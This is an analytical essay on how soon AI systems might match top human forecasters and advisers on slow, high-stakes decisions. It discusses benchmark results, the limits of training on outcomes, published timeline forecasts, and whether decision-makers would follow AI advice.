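By the summer of 2026, AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that close within months. AI could catch up on advice about big, slow decisions within a few years, or it could take decades, because what helped it catch up at forecasting works less well there. Most of the dates that researchers and pundits have given are also for something other than advice.

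### Why it could be soon

A language model can draw on far more reading than any human adviser. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) calculate that a person reading day and night would need more than 164,000 years to get through the training text of a leading model of early 2024. Wide reading helps an adviser find precedents. A minister's staff may know how three or four neighbouring countries buy vaccines, while a model may also have read how navies pay shipyards to stay open between orders. Csaszar and colleagues make a similar point about business, where a model can draw on millions of comparable cases and descriptions of markets, far more than any one person's experience covers.

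Consistency should help too. In the hiring example earlier, perfect consistency alone raised a judge's accuracy from 0.28 to 0.35. Models have only part of this advantage, since they still give contradictory answers from one conversation to the next. Csaszar and colleagues also note that using a model instead of people replaces errors that vary from person to person with errors that repeat. In their venture tournament, the rankings by all but the smallest version of GPT-5 correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97, so a second opinion from another of these versions would add little.

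AI can also search through many options cheaply. In a debate between strategy scholars, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), Felipe Csaszar points out that chess programs combine a fairly rough judgement of each position with a search through billions of them. A worse judge can give better advice this way. Suppose a ministry's options differ in value with a standard deviation of 10 million euros, and an adviser rates *n* of them and recommends the one with the highest rating. If the values follow a bell curve, the recommended option beats a typical one by an average of

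*c* × *m* × 10 million euros.

Here *c* is the correlation between the ratings and the true values, and *m* is how many standard deviations the top rating is above the average. For ten options *m* is about 1.54, and for 1,000 it is about 3.24. An expert with a *c* of 0.6 and time to rate ten options gains 9.2 million euros. An AI with a *c* of 0.4 that rates 1,000 options gains 13 million.

The options have to differ substantially, because small variations on one plan add little. A long search also turns up plans that the AI overrates. For example, if its ratings ignore the cost of freezers, its highest-rated plan will probably need a lot of them.

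Finally, developers can train models on outcomes as well as on what experts wrote. A model trained only to imitate experts has little chance of surpassing them, but training on outcomes doesn't have that limit. Suppose experts give a 3% chance to a kind of event that really happens 6% of the time. A model that imitates them will also give 3%. But a developer can have the model forecast thousands of past events it hasn't seen, calculate a Brier score for each forecast, and adjust the model to improve its scores. The expected Brier score is best when the forecast equals the true chance, so this training pulls the model towards 6%, even if no expert ever gave that figure.

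### Why it could take much longer

That kind of training needs many outcomes. In the example, saying 6% instead of 3% improves the Brier score by only 0.0009 on average, and luck easily hides such a small gain. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error after about 1,000 events, which is roughly when a lead stops looking like luck. ForecastBench alone publishes that many short-term questions in a month, but flu pandemics come only a few times a century.

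Recommendations are harder still, because nobody sees the results of the rejected options. Csaszar is optimistic about AI strategists, but he calls the lack of a clear score the main bottleneck. He wants his field to build tests in which AI predicts how share prices will react to companies' announcements, or experts compare AI plans with human ones. These tests would produce more training data, though not necessarily about good advice. A share price on the day of a merger reflects what investors think of the merger, not whether the two companies will work well together. Experts who grade plans may also favor plans like those they would have written.

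Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who took part in the same debate, says a company that has run hundreds of marketing campaigns may have enough results to train a model for such routine decisions. For major decisions where a company needs something new, she says it isn't clear what the correct answers in the training data would look like.

Much useful knowledge also never gets written down. The official who handles vaccine contracts may know that this manufacturer always drops its price on the last day, and that the northern clinics are about to lose half their nurses. Mari Sako, a management scholar at Oxford, compares strategists to doctors and argues that diagnosis will be easier for AI than treatment, which depends on know-how from practice. The minister could tell the AI what her officials know, but only if she realised that it mattered. Hullman cites research from 2025 in which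 language models were good at finding a small detail in a long text but surprisingly poor at noticing that something was missing, though newer models may do better.

This gives the world's best epidemiologist less of an advantage over the AI than it gives the ministry's own official. The epidemiologist is an outsider who doesn't know about the nurses either, and has to ask the same people the AI would.

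Some situations have no close precedent. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, told the New York Times that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition" (Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). But people also have only the past to learn from, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that expert intuition is unreliable without regular patterns and quick feedback. A lack of precedents should therefore make both human and AI advice worse, and it isn't obvious which would suffer more. The models that projected an epidemic's growth past its peak failed in this way, but nobody gave human experts the same test.

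### Does strategy need theories that aren't in the data?

Felin and Holweg raise the more basic objection that a language model's claims reflect how often similar claims appear in its training text. They imagine a model trained on everything written by 1633, when Galileo was on trial for saying that the Earth moves around the Sun. Almost all of that text supported the opposite view, so the model would call Galileo deluded. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, a respected astronomer whose predictions about human affairs were popular.

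"Theory Is All You Need" argues that people can believe something that goes beyond the evidence, work out what would have to be true for it to hold, and run experiments that produce new evidence. The paper calls this "data-belief asymmetry". Its main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought it was impossible. Anyone who studied the data and then gave extra weight to eminent scientists would have become more confident in the wrong answer. On this view, business strategy is similar, because a company earns unusual profits by being right about something its rivals dismiss.

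In the 2026 debate, Csaszar replies that people, too, learn only from the past. He adds that an AI may not need to think like a person to get good results, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School says that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier research, and that most innovation recombines existing ideas. He also thinks critics should compare AI with human experts, not with a perfect reasoner. In one study he cites, experienced dentists missed about half of cavities. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) warns that pointing out how AI differs from human thought can lead people to underestimate what it can do.

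Flight is a poor example for Felin and Holweg's case if the question is whether AI can beat the best experts. Kelvin, Newcomb and LeConte were among the best experts a government could have asked, and an AI that repeated their opinion would have given equally good advice.

The Wrights are also famous because they turned out to be right. Suppose 200 inventors each believe something that most experts reject, and two of them are correct. A client who invests equally in all 200 breaks even only if each success returns 100 times the amount invested in it. To do better, someone has to identify those two in advance, and stories about successful rebels don't show that people can.

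Felin offers more direct evidence in Chatterji and colleagues. One study found that venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools (not necessarily language models) invested more in start-ups that resembled past successes, and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became huge. That hurts investors whose returns depend on a few big winners. Another study found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. But an AI could use that predictor too, since it is a pattern in past data.

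Felin also points to Ranke-4B, a set of models from researchers in Zurich, each trained only on text from before a cutoff date between 1913 and 1946. He says they can summarise the opinions of their time but can't reason usefully about the future. He gives no test results, and these models are tiny by current standards.

The 2024 paper says that a language model is "not able to generate new knowledge or solve new problems". That claim now looks too strong, at least in mathematics, if AI has solved a Millennium Problem, as Astral Codex Ten implies. But mathematicians can check a proof, while feedback on strategy is much poorer, so success in mathematics would be weak evidence of how well AI can advise on strategy.

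The introduction to the special issue that contains the debate, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, sorts strategic questions into four levels by how much causal reasoning they need. The last two columns below apply these levels to the minister.

| Strategist's question | The minister's version | When could anyone score the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen if this continues? | How many people will catch flu this winter? | Within months |
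| What happens if we do X? | Would text reminders raise vaccination rates? | Within a year, using a trial |
| What if we did Y instead, which is new to us? | Could we pay vaccine makers as navies pay shipyards? | After several years, if somebody tries it |
| What new approach would make Z possible? | How could we make pandemics rare? | Perhaps after decades |

The most demanding questions also take the longest to score, so AI may improve on the last two rows much later than on the first, even if Felin and Holweg are wrong about what AI can do in principle.

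### Which dates have people given?

The forecasts below measure different things.

| Source and date | What AI would do | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Silver, forecaster, 2025 | Match top human forecasters | In 10 to 15 years |
| Tyler Cowen, economist, 2025 | The same | In 1 to 2 years |
| FRI's trend line, January 2026 | Match superforecasters on ForecastBench | October 2026 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | Pass its professional forecasters | Mid-2027 |
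| FRI's panel, February 2026 | Beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts), 2033 (public) |
| FRI's panel, April–May 2026 | Outperform most professionals at almost all office work | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported the disagreement between Silver and Cowen when it updated ForecastBench. An AI system passed the superforecasters on that benchmark at the end of June 2026, though the difference was well within the margin of error. On this measure, Cowen was right and Silver's timeline was far too long, unless Silver meant a harder test.

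FRI's trend line predicted a date about three months too late. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group on its panel, and their median prediction was at least a year and a half too late. Good Judgment points out that many of those who expected an early date didn't think it would mean much. One wrote that with enough attempts, some AI system would eventually pass by luck. If 20 systems are slightly too weak and each has a 5% chance of a lucky score, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The first system to pass a benchmark will therefore tend to pass before AI has really caught up.

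Metaculus based its projection on models given one standard prompt and no scaffold. It also expected AI to pass the site's ordinary users by April 2026. That forecast was somewhat too early, since the best plain models were still only approaching those users a month later, according to Astral Codex Ten. In July, Scott Alexander combined the trend for plain models with the benefit of a good scaffold and estimated that the best AI systems would match the professionals in about six months. Results from the spring contest, published two months after his estimate, showed that a team of bots had already almost matched them.

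The last row of the table is the furthest from forecasting and comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel predicted when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it by 2050. Together, these figures imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050.

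AI could become the best adviser in the world long before it meets this definition, because advisers don't need to be good at every office job. It could also meet the definition without beating the best epidemiologist, who is far above the 90th percentile, let alone a team of six specialists.

The same survey also asked a question closer to advice: whether AI would make people in the United States better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 58% expected people to get better. Among the public, 37% expected people to get better and 39% expected them to get worse. The question is about people's own abilities, though, and AI could give excellent advice while leaving its users worse at deciding without it.

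Sam Altman said that an AI chief executive would "clearly" outperform him "someday". His prediction is about decisions themselves, but he gave no date.

### How good are forecasts about AI?

Before the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup ended, the site's users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning it and a 95% chance of winning some cup before 2030. A bot then won, which settled both forecasts. The first gets a poor Brier score of 0.72 and the second a nearly perfect 0.0025.

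One surprise like this is weak evidence that the 15% was wrong, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. Suppose you think the bots' true chance was equally likely to be 15% or 40%. After a bot wins, the probability that it was 40% rises to about 73%. That supports the higher figure but is far from proof, and luck plays a large part in a contest of about fifty questions.

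Forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress are more worrying. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI score on a very hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In earlier research, experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

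The programming result looks less dramatic on closer inspection. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two. Still, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems only about 5% of the time.

AI also progressed faster than forecast on task length. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete at least 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In April and May 2026, FRI's experts and superforecasters expected this figure to rise from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

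Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations for these errors. One is that AI's abilities tend to rise together, so a single mistake about the overall pace makes dozens of forecasts wrong. If the errors in 20 forecasts correlate at 0.8, the 20 together carry only about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasts. On this view, forecasters had some bad luck, and their next errors could just as easily be in the opposite direction.

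The other explanation is that good forecasters use a method that doesn't suit predicting AI. They usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for what is new. In most fields this beats reasoning from one big idea, but with AI, reasoning from the "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to its computing power and data may have worked better.

The second explanation fits the record somewhat better. Correlation can explain many errors in one year, but forecasters see that year's results before forecasting again, so their errors shouldn't keep going the same way. If each year's forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, five straight years of underestimates would happen about 3% of the time. FRI's simple trend line also came much closer on ForecastBench than its panel did. However, lists of failed forecasts leave out the successful ones,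 and Metaculus's trend for plain models was too fast.

This is a good reason to give less weight to a date such as 2050, but not to make every forecast about advice earlier by the same amount. The underestimates were mostly about tasks that anyone can score quickly. Advice is slow to score, which is the main reason to expect it to take longer.

### What do longer tasks and higher scores show?

Six specialists who work for six weeks put in about 1,440 hours. Reaching that task length from METR's figure of about three hours would take almost nine doublings. If the length doubled every six months, that would take about four and a half years, but AI would not necessarily then advise as well as the team.

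The ability to complete longer tasks would remove a practical limit on AI advisers. A model that can work for days without losing track could read the whole vaccine contract, build a cost model, compare 30 countries and correct its own calculations. But METR's tasks involve software, where a tester can check whether the result works. A recommendation to enter a war might take an afternoon to write and 20 years to judge, so its difficulty has little to do with how many hours the work takes.

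An 80% success rate is also low for work with several steps. If a plan needs five such tasks, each with an independent 80% chance of success, all five succeed only about 33% of the time. Hullman cites research suggesting that models' reliability has improved more slowly than their abilities.

High scores on general tests also do not reliably predict good advice. In the venture tournament, the Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI systems, although they were among the leaders on most common benchmarks. A small version of Google's Gemma did better than a version several times its size. The tournament included only 30 projects, so some of this may be luck. Still, these rankings and the newer models' poor results in the battery game suggest that a company should test an adviser on decisions like its own.

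### Would anyone follow the advice?

Even an AI that gave better advice than any person might change few decisions. By Gans's formula, if a minister is right 60% of the time on her own and follows the AI one time in five, improving the AI's accuracy from 75% to 95% raises her accuracy by only four percentage points.

The special issue's introduction argues that organisations will hand decisions to AI where they can measure its performance, whether or not its reasoning is deep. If so, supermarkets will let AI set stock levels long before governments let it choose between sanctions and talks, even if it is equally good at both. Alexander says it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously. He thinks people in AI safety will adopt forecasts sooner, since many already trust forecasting.

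Companies have another reason to hesitate. Some strategy scholars argue that AI can't give a company a lasting advantage if all its rivals can buy the same system. If an AI correctly tells two supermarket chains that a town could support one more shop, and both open one, both may lose money. Csaszar replies that everybody had access to the internet in the 1990s too, yet Amazon and Google used it far better than others. The objection matters less to a health ministry, which loses little if neighbouring countries also get good advice, unless they are competing for scarce supplies such as vaccines.

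Some clients will have the opposite problem and follow AI too readily. The sociologist James Evans reports in the same debate that people who received one polished AI recommendation accepted it with little thought. They felt confident but were bad at telling true new information from false. They did better when AIs with opposing biases argued in front of them. Accuracy also rose sharply when the researchers biased the AI for or against the user's first opinion, but confidence fell. A ministry that chose its AI adviser by how sure its officials felt afterwards could therefore pick the worse one.
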